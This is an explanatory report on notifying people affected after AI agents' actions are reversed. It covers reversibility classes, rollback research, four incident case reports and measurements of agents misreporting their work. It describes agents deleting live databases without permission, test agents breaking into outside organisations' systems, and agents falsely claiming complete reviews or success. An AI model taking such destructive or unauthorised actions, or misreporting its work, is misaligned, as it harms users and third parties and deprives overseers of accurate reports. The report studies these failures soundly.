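# What People Should Be Told When an AI Agent's Action Is Reversed

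## What a reversal undoes and whom it affects

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by acting on other systems, for example by editing files, making and cancelling bookings, moving money or sending messages. When an agent makes a mistake, the organisation that runs it can often restore the changed system within minutes. Somebody must still decide what to tell the people whom the mistake affected in the meantime. Other fields have faced similar problems for decades. Companies write to customers after a data breach, hospitals tell patients about medical errors, and manufacturers recall products.

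In an invented example, a car-rental firm uses an agent to manage its booking system. At 09:00 the agent wrongly cancels 400 bookings, and each customer gets an automatic cancellation email. At 09:50 the firm restores all 400. By then 120 customers have read the email, and 9 of those have paid to book a car elsewhere.

The error is gone from the firm's database, but the customers are now in three different positions: 280 noticed nothing, 111 read the email and came to believe something false but lost no money, and 9 lost money. These counts are as of 09:50 and will change. The harm may still be growing even though the repair is complete, because restoring a booking doesn't correct what the customer believes about it. One of the 111 may rent another car at 10:30, and one of the 280 may open the email at lunchtime and read about a cancellation that no longer exists.

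### The people around an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's *user* as whoever issues the initial request. Here, that might be an employee who asked the agent to clear out duplicate bookings. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does, here the rental firm. The *developer* built the agent or the model inside it, and may never hear of the incident. The 400 customers are outsiders, since they have none of these roles. They are also *affected persons*, meaning people whose data, money, plans or beliefs the action changed. A user can be an affected person too, for example when their assistant books them the wrong flight.

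According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer science's concept of an agent involves only the agent and the programmer or user who gives it an objective. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also covers the third party the agent deals with, and its rules about the third party depend on what that party knows about the arrangement.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that an operator can hold a complete *action log* (the system's own record of the agent's actions, as opposed to the agent's account of them) while the affected person has no notice, no reference number for the action and no way to get it corrected. The paper suggests that outsiders may need to know only which action involved them, what authority was behind it, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. To see how many of these mechanisms are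 publicly visible, Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Access to tools was clearly visible in 40 and monitoring records in 37. Recovery was clearly visible in 2, and a way for someone to challenge an action in 1. Operators may have recovery procedures that they don't publish, so the audit can't show how many lack them. But the low numbers are harder to dismiss because Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose documents rich in technical detail.

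### Reversal, compensation and what remains

A *reversal* returns a changed system to its earlier state. *Compensation* makes up for an action that nobody can undo exactly, for instance with a refund. A *remaining effect* is whatever a reversal leaves behind, such as an email that someone has already read.

Unlike all of these, a *flag* can come before anyone knows whether there was an error. It marks an action as suspect and under review, whether or not the operator has reversed it. If a monitoring tool had flagged the 400 cancellations at 09:10 because so many in one minute was unusual, the firm would have had 400 flagged bookings without yet knowing whether the cancellations were errors. Banks already work this way. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites the account freezes and review requests that certain banking activity triggers. If a check had stopped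 the cancellations before they took effect, they would have been a *near miss*, an error caught before it did harm.

The idea of compensation comes from databases. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) traces it to the "saga" pattern of 1987, which divides a long job into steps and gives each one a compensating step. If the job fails late, the compensating steps run in reverse order. Some recent agent systems copy the pattern. *POLAR* (2026) describes one in which a dedicated "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of everything the system has done.

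Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions by what undoing them would take. Reading a file changes nothing, so there is nothing to undo. Creating a file has an exact inverse, which is deleting it. Booking a ticket has no exact inverse, but the agent can compensate by cancelling it for a fee. A settled payment can be neither reversed nor compensated for. They then show that once an agent has taken an action that conflicts with what the user wants, no planning method can avoid the cost of compensating if the action is compensable, or fully satisfy the user if it is irreversible. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the result is more a clarification than a discovery. But it usefully separates the agent's own context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the world, where no planner can unsend a delivered email.

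### When exact restoration is possible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the agent acted. The person or organisation the agent works for must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The rental firm can meet the first two requirements for all 400 bookings, but it fails the third for all of them because every customer received the cancellation email, including the 280 who had not yet read it.

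These requirements divide actions into five classes. Several of the examples below involve Git, a program that programmers use to keep successive versions of their files.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Example from Waghmare and Sufi's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changes | Act | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen change | Act, then notify | Saving an ordinary new version in Git, which one command takes back |
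| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a bounded cost, to an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table; deleting it can leave an empty internal table behind |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Clearing the changes lined up for the next Git version; a partial selection does not come back when the agent adds the file again |
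| R4, irreversible | Nothing suffices | Never act alone | Committing a change to database rows; a later undo command finds no open transaction |

This scheme includes notification only for restorable actions, which by definition outsiders haven't seen. For anything worse, the agent must ask permission beforehand. That is a sensible way to govern agents, but it doesn't help once a mistake has reached 400 inboxes.

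The classes also depend on preparation and circumstance. When the experimenters had saved the old database values in advance, a reverse update restored an "irreversibly" changed row. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

The schemes disagree about email. Waghmare and Sufi class intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because a deletion or a backup changes only the sender's systems and not what the reader now knows. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also treats a sent email as irreversible. Zhai and colleagues, however, list it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. The car-rental case suggests that each view fits some of the readers. A prompt correction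 leaves most of the 111 roughly where they would have been anyway, but it reaches the 9 after they have paid.

Such labels could mislead anyone who uses them to decide whom to notify. Waghmare and Sufi currently classify a change that merely triggers a notification by the change itself, not by the notification. A cancelled booking could therefore count as restorable even though 120 people read the automatic email about it. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge the problem and say that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

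How common irreversible actions are depends on what one counts. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call. Of these, 203 change something, and 115 of those are labelled irreversible. The labels are drafts and probably lenient, because when Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, the new rating was higher than the draft in 67 cases and lower in 6. Of 31 tools with the draft label "restorable", one kept it.

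Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines actual use instead. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents running on the company's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The company's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and nearly half came from software engineering, where version histories are routine. Agents presumably use most of their calls to look things up and edit drafts. Even so, 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions.

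### Repairs that cause new harm

Restoring an earlier state can harm people by erasing their later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and a second writer then change it, and tested three ways of undoing the agent's edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all 8 cases. A second procedure restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it left the file alone in all 8 cases and kept the later work. A third procedure merged the versions. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later work in the 4 cases where the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left the file alone in the 4 where they were on the same line.

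The same pattern appeared in databases. An agent created a table, someone added a row, and deleting the table also deleted the row in both trials, although the database then matched its original state. In Git, after a colleague had saved a later version, the standard undo command reversed the colleague's version and left the agent's in place. These were small, artificial set-ups chosen to test particular claims about recovery, so they don't show how often this happens in offices. They do show that people who used a system after the agent acted can lose work even when it is accurate to say that the system is back as it was.

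This could easily happen to the rental firm. If a new customer took one of the freed cars at 09:30, restoring the 09:00 copy of the booking table would delete her reservation. She had no cancelled booking before that, so she would not appear on any list of the original 400.

Repairs can also repeat an action. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a change goes through but the confirmation gets lost. For example, an agent charges a subscription, the connection drops, and the agent can't tell whether the customer has paid. When agents took the common approach of simply trying again, 53% of 960 trials ended in a duplicate effect, such as a second charge. The main experiment used two small open models, and the result depended heavily on the service receiving the requests. All 400 trials produced duplicates when the service had no protection against repeats. Duplicate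 subscription charges fell from 60% of trials to none when each request carried a key that let the service recognise a repeat. An operator needs to check for duplicates before telling customers that it has fixed a problem.

### Rollback in research and in proposals

Researchers usually call reversal *rollback*, and they have written little about it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that carry memory, permissions and other records from one task to the next. Of these works, 269 involve retrieving stored information, but only 27 expose any rollback mechanism. The share that do was zero before 2025 and reached 9.5% in 2026.

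The figure of 27 is uncertain. Two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either marked as involving rollback, and the count combines undoing an agent's stored memory, backing out of a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Works on undoing outside effects, which is what matters to the rental customers, are rarer than the total suggests. Still, the gap between 269 and 27 is so wide that it would remain even if many works were miscounted.

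Ding and colleagues also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes, but their survey stops at June 2026. Sah and colleagues have since reported that agents recovered in 47% of the trials in which they could do the task when no fault occurred. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) lists several systems that return an agent to an earlier state. Still, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes the ability of computer-using agents to recover by themselves as largely unexplored.

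IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a commercial "rewind" product from the security company Rubrik. The product takes snapshots of files, databases and code and can restore them. A Rubrik manager warned that bank transfers and actions outside the company using the agent are harder to undo.

Chan and colleagues give the fullest proposal for rollbacks as a public facility. It would include a mechanism that voids or undoes an agent's action and an interface through which people can request this. Banks already void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies take content down. The proposal would extend such arrangements to fields that lack them and prepare for much heavier demand. Besides undoing mistakes, rollbacks could limit the spread of malicious messages from agent to agent. They could also make people more willing to let agents trade, if both sides agreed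 in advance to reverse any deal in which an independent party found that one agent had manipulated the other.

Chan and colleagues see several obstacles to rollbacks. Merchants may resist them, because demand is hard to forecast when customers can undo orders at unpredictable rates. Physical harm can't be undone, so it has to be prevented or compensated. Cheap and easy reversal also creates moral hazard, because developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to watch their agents, while whoever runs the rollback system bears the cost. Insurance premiums, deductibles or co-payments might shift some of that cost back to developers and users. The open questions they list include how people could abuse rollbacks, but not what to tell people whom the action had already reached before it was undone.

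### What a notice has to settle

A *notice* is a message to an affected person about an error, a reversal or a flag. The rental firm has to decide what its notices should say, how detailed they should be, and when to send them.

The groups need different information. The 111 need to know that they still have a car. The 9 need to know that too, and whether the firm will pay for the other car. It isn't obvious that the firm should write to the 280 at all. A message may worry people who have lost nothing, but without one, they have a false cancellation email in their inboxes and nothing to correct it.

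At 09:10 the firm might know only that something looks wrong. By 09:50 it might know that the bookings are back, but it might not learn why the agent cancelled them until some days later. An early notice could stop a customer from booking elsewhere, but it is also more likely to contain a mistake.

The *level of detail* is how finely a notice describes events, and whether it covers one action or many. The firm could send a single sentence about "some bookings this morning", or tell each customer when their booking disappeared and came back. The fuller version lets customers check their own case but takes longer to read. If operators send notices often, readers may develop *notice fatigue*, paying less attention as notices become more frequent. Chan and colleagues raise the same worry about people who review flags. Detail may also help someone make a false claim for reversal or a refund. This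 is a form of *gaming*, which means using notices, or the rules about them, to gain something nobody intended them to give.

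## Case reports: what people were told after agent errors

Enough is public about four incidents from 2025 and 2026 to trace who learned what, and when. In two of them, an agent deleted a database, one belonging to an entrepreneur trying out a coding agent from Replit and the other to PocketOS, which supplies booking software to car-rental firms. In the other two, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing for hacking skills got into other organisations' systems.

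All four cases are failures that somebody publicised. An operator that quietly corrects an error leaves no public record, so these cases can't show how operators usually handle notices, and they probably make agents' mistakes look harder to reverse than most are. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also affected outsiders who weren't acting as customers, so they are an imperfect guide to what a firm should write to people who have a booking with it.

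### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from a user's description. The agent deleted the application's live database during a "code freeze", when nobody should have changed anything. According to Fortune, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin got his first explanation by questioning the agent. It replied that it had run commands without permission and that a rollback would not work. Replit later confirmed the deletion, but Lemkin found that the answer about the rollback was wrong when he recovered the data himself. He suspected that the agent had either made up the answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

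The false claim in that answer, that the data was gone for good, could have done more harm than the true explanation of the loss did good. It could have led Lemkin to rebuild the data by hand or abandon the project, and the explanation didn't help him get the data back.

Lemkin could have checked what the agent told him. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described how to return a project to an earlier checkpoint, including database changes, and it mocked him for taking the agent's word. That criticism is only partly fair, because the guide described a rollback of the "development environment" and the agent had deleted a live database. A worried reader could reasonably have doubted that the instructions applied. A rollback would also have discarded any work Lemkin had done since the checkpoint.

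Lemkin posted about the deletion on July 18. By July 23 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had replied publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable" and that users could restore an entire project with one click. His reply corrected the agent's answer, but Lemkin no longer needed the correction by then. Masad also announced a separation between test and live databases to prevent the agent from doing the same thing again.

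Neither Fortune nor The Stack mentions any message to the executives and companies in the database. They may not have needed one, since the data was recovered and, according to The Stack, "production" was a grand word for what looked like a quickly built test project. If nobody had relied on the records while they were missing, the recovery left those people where they had been before. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge the agent's claim. That is good advice for a user with access to the system, but people who are only listed in the database cannot follow it.

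### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS case closely resembles the invented car-rental example. PocketOS makes software that rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent from Cursor deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it at Railway, a hosting provider.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a long post on X the next day, and the hosting company ETC Maryland later reprinted it. The deletion took nine seconds. Within ten minutes Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, who answered that this should not have been possible. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

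Meanwhile Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning renters arrived to collect their cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

So the rental firms heard from their supplier within about a day, and he offered practical help at the same time. Neither his post nor the news coverage quotes a notice to them, so exactly what he told them isn't public. There is no sign that anyone warned the renters before they set out. Warning them would have been difficult, because the agent had deleted the records of who had booked. The newest rental firms were also missing from the restored database, although PocketOS's payment provider was still billing them. An operator that keeps its contact list only in the system its agent can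 damage may be unable to notify the people affected.

If Crane told the firms that Saturday that three months of bookings were lost, he was honest but mistaken. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Cooper later told ABC News the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Railway had kept separate off-site copies. The agent had deleted the database through an old route that also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen, so the first wrong message about recovery came from Railway's own interface.

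Railway's silence made matters worse. In his post, Crane took it to mean either that the data was gone and Railway was working out how to say so, or that Railway had no real means of recovery. Both explanations were wrong, and the post had more than 6.8 million views within the week. Railway could have said on Friday evening that it kept off-site copies and was checking whether they included PocketOS's data, without promising to recover it. The firms would still have had renters at the counter on Saturday, but they might have spent less of the day re-entering old bookings.

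Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes the recovery as apparently complete. The recovery probably created more work for the rental firms, since those that had rebuilt their bookings by hand now had two versions of them. They needed a second message explaining which version to trust.

They might also have wondered who was responsible. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" to which the customer had given full permissions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor, or from Anthropic, whose model the agent used. Rental firms had contracts with PocketOS and probably not with the other companies, so PocketOS had to explain, even though only Railway knew whether the data still existed.

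### Hugging Face and OpenAI, July 2026

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems, cut off access on July 13, and published a notice three days later. The notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is unusually careful to separate what the company knew from what it didn't. An AI agent system had carried out the intrusion, but Hugging Face didn't know which model the system used. The intruder had reached "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. Hugging Face had found no tampering with public models and was still working out whether the incident affected customers' or partners' data. It promised to contact affected parties directly "as required".

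It also advised everyone to replace their access tokens, the credentials that give software access to an account, and to check recent account activity. This was sensible advice before anyone knew who was affected, because replacing a token takes little effort and helps whatever the investigation finds. But users saw this advice only if they came across the notice. One reader asked in the comments whether there was a feed for future security notices.

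A week after Hugging Face had shut out the agents that attacked it, OpenAI learned that they were its own. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave in August. On July 16, the day of the notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about the attack, apparently as a possible victim. On July 19, OpenAI found suspicious activity in its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in its investigation. OpenAI realised that the attacker was its own test when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled those credentials because the attacker had used them.

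OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI had something like a warning about seven weeks before it could tell anyone outside the company what had happened, but the warning never reached the people who could have acted on it.

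On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible for the breach, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and describing a second, unreleased model. It called its findings preliminary and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert but omits Hugging Face's part in identifying the source. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' accounts of the route differed materially and that OpenAI hadn't said what data the agents had accessed or for how long. A Hugging Face customer would have wanted to know about the data and the dates first.

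Pressure for more followed quickly. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promised a technical report on July 24 but gave no date for it. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* shows the affected company's own chief executive asking for the details of the hack to be released. The story then changed several times:

- On July 27 Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, which identified five customer datasets among the material the agents had reached. It later corrected the duration: the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its own systems.
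- On July 28 OpenAI disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other companies' services, plus a few more during other tests. It added that the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release.
- On July 30 Hugging Face clarified that the people who maintain the test OpenAI was using had played no part in the incident. It also softened its description of the five datasets, which it now said only appeared to be connected with the test's answers.
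- On August 26 OpenAI published its full report and said that the research prototype had been the main driver. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day.

Most of the Hugging Face changes described here come from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which argues that they weren't a failure of reporting. In his view, changing the claims silently would have been a failure, but a dated correction preserves what each company knew at the time. This seems right, and the July 16 notice supports it. Hugging Face had said little and had marked what it was still checking, so the later findings mostly filled gaps. "Several credentials" does look mild beside the later finding that the agents had opened a single stored secret containing 136 keys, but the advice to replace tokens needed no correction.

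The July 30 clarification involved a different sort of harm, because readers of the earlier version could have concluded that the test's maintainers were implicated. A detailed notice that misstates a third party's role can harm people the original error did not affect, and a vaguer notice would have left the maintainers out.

Dubach also warns against a reassurance that is accurate but easy to misread. Hugging Face found that no unauthorised software had reached its users, but the agents had obtained permission to change some of its code. He recommends separate sentences for what the intruder accessed, what it changed and what reached the public, and he labels each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. An operator could use the same labels in an ordinary notice. For example, "We have restored your booking" would be confirmed, and "we think the agent mistook it for a duplicate"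 would be assessed.

OpenAI said it was notifying the companies that ran the services, so whether the owners of the four accounts heard anything presumably depended on those companies. Hugging Face had promised to contact affected customers directly, but such messages don't normally become public.

### Anthropic, July 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday, July 23, and eventually covered 141,006 test runs. By Friday, Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. It notified the organisations on Monday, July 27, and told the public on July 30.

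The organisations waited three days for notice after the discovery, including a weekend. But the earliest incidents dated from April, so at least one organisation may have gone three months or more without knowing. Any rule that requires "prompt" notice has to specify whether the time runs from the incident or from its discovery, because an operator that never reviews its logs could not break a rule that counts only from discovery.

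The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic held the records but the organisations had not been told, which is the gap Shi and DiFranzo describe. Hugging Face could detect and contain an intrusion without OpenAI's help, but these two would probably not have found out unless Anthropic had looked. Anthropic looked because a competitor had published its own failure, and that public notice led within about a week to private notices at organisations unconnected to that competitor.

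The third organisation had still not been in touch when the public post appeared. Anthropic named none of the three and held back most of the transcripts to protect the organisations. That is understandable, but the third organisation could read the post without recognising itself, so an anonymous post is a poor substitute for direct contact.

There may have been others to tell. In one incident, software that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems, and Anthropic traced one of those systems to one of the three organisations. It also told the public registry that had hosted the software. The post doesn't mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems. Some of these may have been automated scanners that install every new package to check it, and their owners perhaps had little to be warned about.

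Anthropic wrote that the post reflected its current understanding and that it would update the post if details changed. The one correction it has marked there, on August 3, fixed the name of the test in the OpenAI incident. Anthropic's account was harder to check than Hugging Face's or OpenAI's, so the single correction does not prove that it was more accurate. Hugging Face and OpenAI each had records of the same events, and outsiders they had mentioned could object. The organisations in Anthropic's account were anonymous and, as far as anyone knows, have given no account of their own to compare with it. Anthropic said that it was in talks with METR about an outside review with access to all the transcripts, which would be the obvious way to check its account.

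### The four cases compared

| | Replit | PocketOS | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | The user, who questioned the agent | PocketOS, the operator | Hugging Face, the affected organisation | Anthropic, the operator, in a review of old tests |
| Who told whom | The agent told the user; the user and Replit's chief executive told the public | PocketOS told Railway and the public, and worked directly with the rental firms | Hugging Face told the public; OpenAI later told Hugging Face and the public | Anthropic told two organisations, tried to reach a third, then told the public |
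| How soon | The agent answered when asked; Replit replied publicly within about five days | Railway knew within ten minutes, the rental firms by the next day | Three days after Hugging Face cut off access; OpenAI named its models five days after that | Three days after discovery, but months after the earliest incident |
| First statement | The data is beyond recovery | Three months of data are missing and may be lost | Some data and credentials accessed; effect on customers not yet known | Three incidents; one organisation not yet reached |
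| Later correction | The user recovered the data | Railway had off-site copies and restored the data | Duration, outsiders' roles, other accounts, which model did most | The name of the test in OpenAI's incident |

In both database cases, the first reports were too pessimistic about recovering the data. At Replit, the agent gave a wrong answer about whether a rollback would work, and may not have checked. At PocketOS, Crane could not establish what copies existed, and for more than a day neither could the people he was dealing with at Railway. "We have deleted your data" and "we cannot get it back" are separate claims that need separate evidence, and the second often takes longer to establish. Until somebody has tried to restore the data, the accurate statement is that nobody knows yet whether it can be recovered.

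The cases also suggest caution about letting an agent write the notice. Crane published the Cursor agent's explanation of the deletion as a written "confession". An agent writes such an explanation afterwards, on request, so it isn't a log of the agent's actions, however frank it sounds. Dubach recommends treating agents' accounts of themselves as leads to check. Two anecdotes can't show how often those accounts are false, though researchers have measured this in other settings.

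Most of the surviving record covers what companies told each other and the press. Much less of it covers what the affected people were told, such as the renters at the counter or the customers whose datasets the agents reached. Some of them may have received good notices, but nobody has published any.

### What the attorneys general asked for

Fifteen US state attorneys general, who enforce consumer-protection law, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 3, soon after the company's disclosure (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They asked the company to preserve its records of when it learned of the intrusion, what it had said publicly, and any earlier cases of unauthorised access by its models. They also asked for protection for whistleblowers and a halt to the tests.

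The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to secure evidence for a possible case. They did not ask it to publish anything or to write to anyone affected, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presents the letter as a demand for openness. The announcement also says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, but OpenAI had explained on July 28 that it never intended to release it. Even officials who followed the case closely enough to sign a letter about it did not pick up every correction.

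Alabama's attorney general went further on August 21, opening an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken the state's deceptive trade practices law. He also subpoenaed all potentially relevant documents, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on November 16, mostly over the safety of its tests but partly over disclosure. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The state says its subpoenas produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents in general terms. Some of those messages may be the direct notices OpenAI said it was sending, in which case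 the lawsuit could eventually make public what an AI company writes to the people its agents have affected.

OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort", including detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI has published a great deal about the Hugging Face incident and California's complaint about disclosure is largely about other incidents. In July OpenAI said it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models had used other people's credentials. *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports 80 or more cyber incidents before the suit. The figures may cover different periods and different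 kinds of event, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

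## Measurements of how accurately agents report their own work

After reversing an agent's action, an operator could ask the same agent to write the notice. The agent can do this in seconds, when nobody else may know the details, but its account may be fluent and wrong. Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work, and several studies from 2026 suggest that agents often misreport their work in more ordinary circumstances too.

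### How often agents misreport

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as agents on five long but feasible review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. The models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every model could take in all the files for a job at once, so none had to skip files because of length. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

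A program then searched the transcript of each run for every file the agent should have reviewed. It counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file. Another AI model compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 409 of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted that the review was incomplete. The agent's report was therefore misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or about 55% of all runs. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but they had warned the reader.

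These rates probably overstate the problem for agents in general, because Smyth and colleagues chose large, tangled collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. Still, checking that each of 400 car-rental bookings has been restored would be similarly long and dull, and an agent could easily report "all bookings restored" without finishing the check.

Reports from everyday use look more accurate, but many still contain unfaithful claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to share, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). Most of the agents in the collection ran on Claude models. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the record of the session up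 to that point, and a second checked the results. They counted claims as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted them or if they went beyond the evidence, so some of the claims they counted may have been true.

A third figure, which Smyth and colleagues cite, comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study analysed 20,574 sessions with agents such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex. It used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying that a failed upload had succeeded. This percentage is a share of objections, not of all sessions or reports, and it excludes false reports that developers missed or worked around without objecting.

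Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, although complaints became rarer overall. Part of the increase may come from the shift toward command-line agents, which have a higher share of misreports than agents built into an editor. Within each type of agent, the increase was not statistically significant.

Agents seldom corrected themselves. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 of the episodes, which cover misreports and other problems. In these episodes, the agent fixed the problem unprompted 3% of the time and after the developer objected 91% of the time. Developers can object easily because they know the project and can reply in the same window. A rental customer who is falsely told "your booking has been restored" can't check the database and may not find out until they reach the counter.

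### What goes wrong in the reports

Yang and colleagues sorted misreports into types using a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The shares below add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one type. The last column gives an example of each type at the invented rental firm.

| Type | Share of claims | How it could appear in the rental firm's notice |
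|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All bookings are back", when three failed to restore |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "This affected 40 customers", when the log lists 400 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | "A duplicate-removal rule caused this", when nobody has tested that |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "We have checked your booking", when the check covered an old backup |

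In one case of misattributed evidence, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but it had tested the old version, which was still running, and the new version had not started. The agent had invented nothing, so to catch this kind of error a reader would have to check what the evidence was about as well as whether it was real.

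This set contains only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded, so the true mix of errors may differ. For instance, wrong counts are easy to notice, but a wrong explanation of a cause can go unnoticed for a long time.

Reports can also mislead without containing a false sentence. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, the model Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 100 runs, but in another 54 it did not mention that it had skipped files. Anyone checking its reports only for false statements would have rated it among the most honest models.

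OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, describes omissions of this kind in newer models. In two of the company's tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An operator could also instruct an agent to list everything it failed to restore or couldn't check. This seems worth doing, but it doesn't guarantee a complete report. Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to describe the scope of the review, and 213 reports still left out the gap.

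### Better agents do not admit failure more often

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, compared two agents on 361 desktop tasks, such as brightening a picture in a slide presentation and saving the result. The stronger agent, which ran on the model qwen3.7-plus, completed 290 tasks. The weaker one, the small open model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 113. The benchmark automatically tests the final files and settings, so the researchers could compare what each agent declared at the end with what it had achieved.

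The stronger agent failed 71 tasks and claimed success in 64 of them. Of the other seven runs, six ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. In one failed run it wrote in its reasoning, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then marked the task as done. The system did correctly turn down 20 impossible tasks, but only in a separate check before the work began.

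The weaker agent declared failure 142 times, but it is unclear how many of those runs ended with a plain admission. Its 214 claims of completion and the 147 runs that reached the step limit already add up to all 361 tasks, so most of the admissions probably came from runs that hit the limit.

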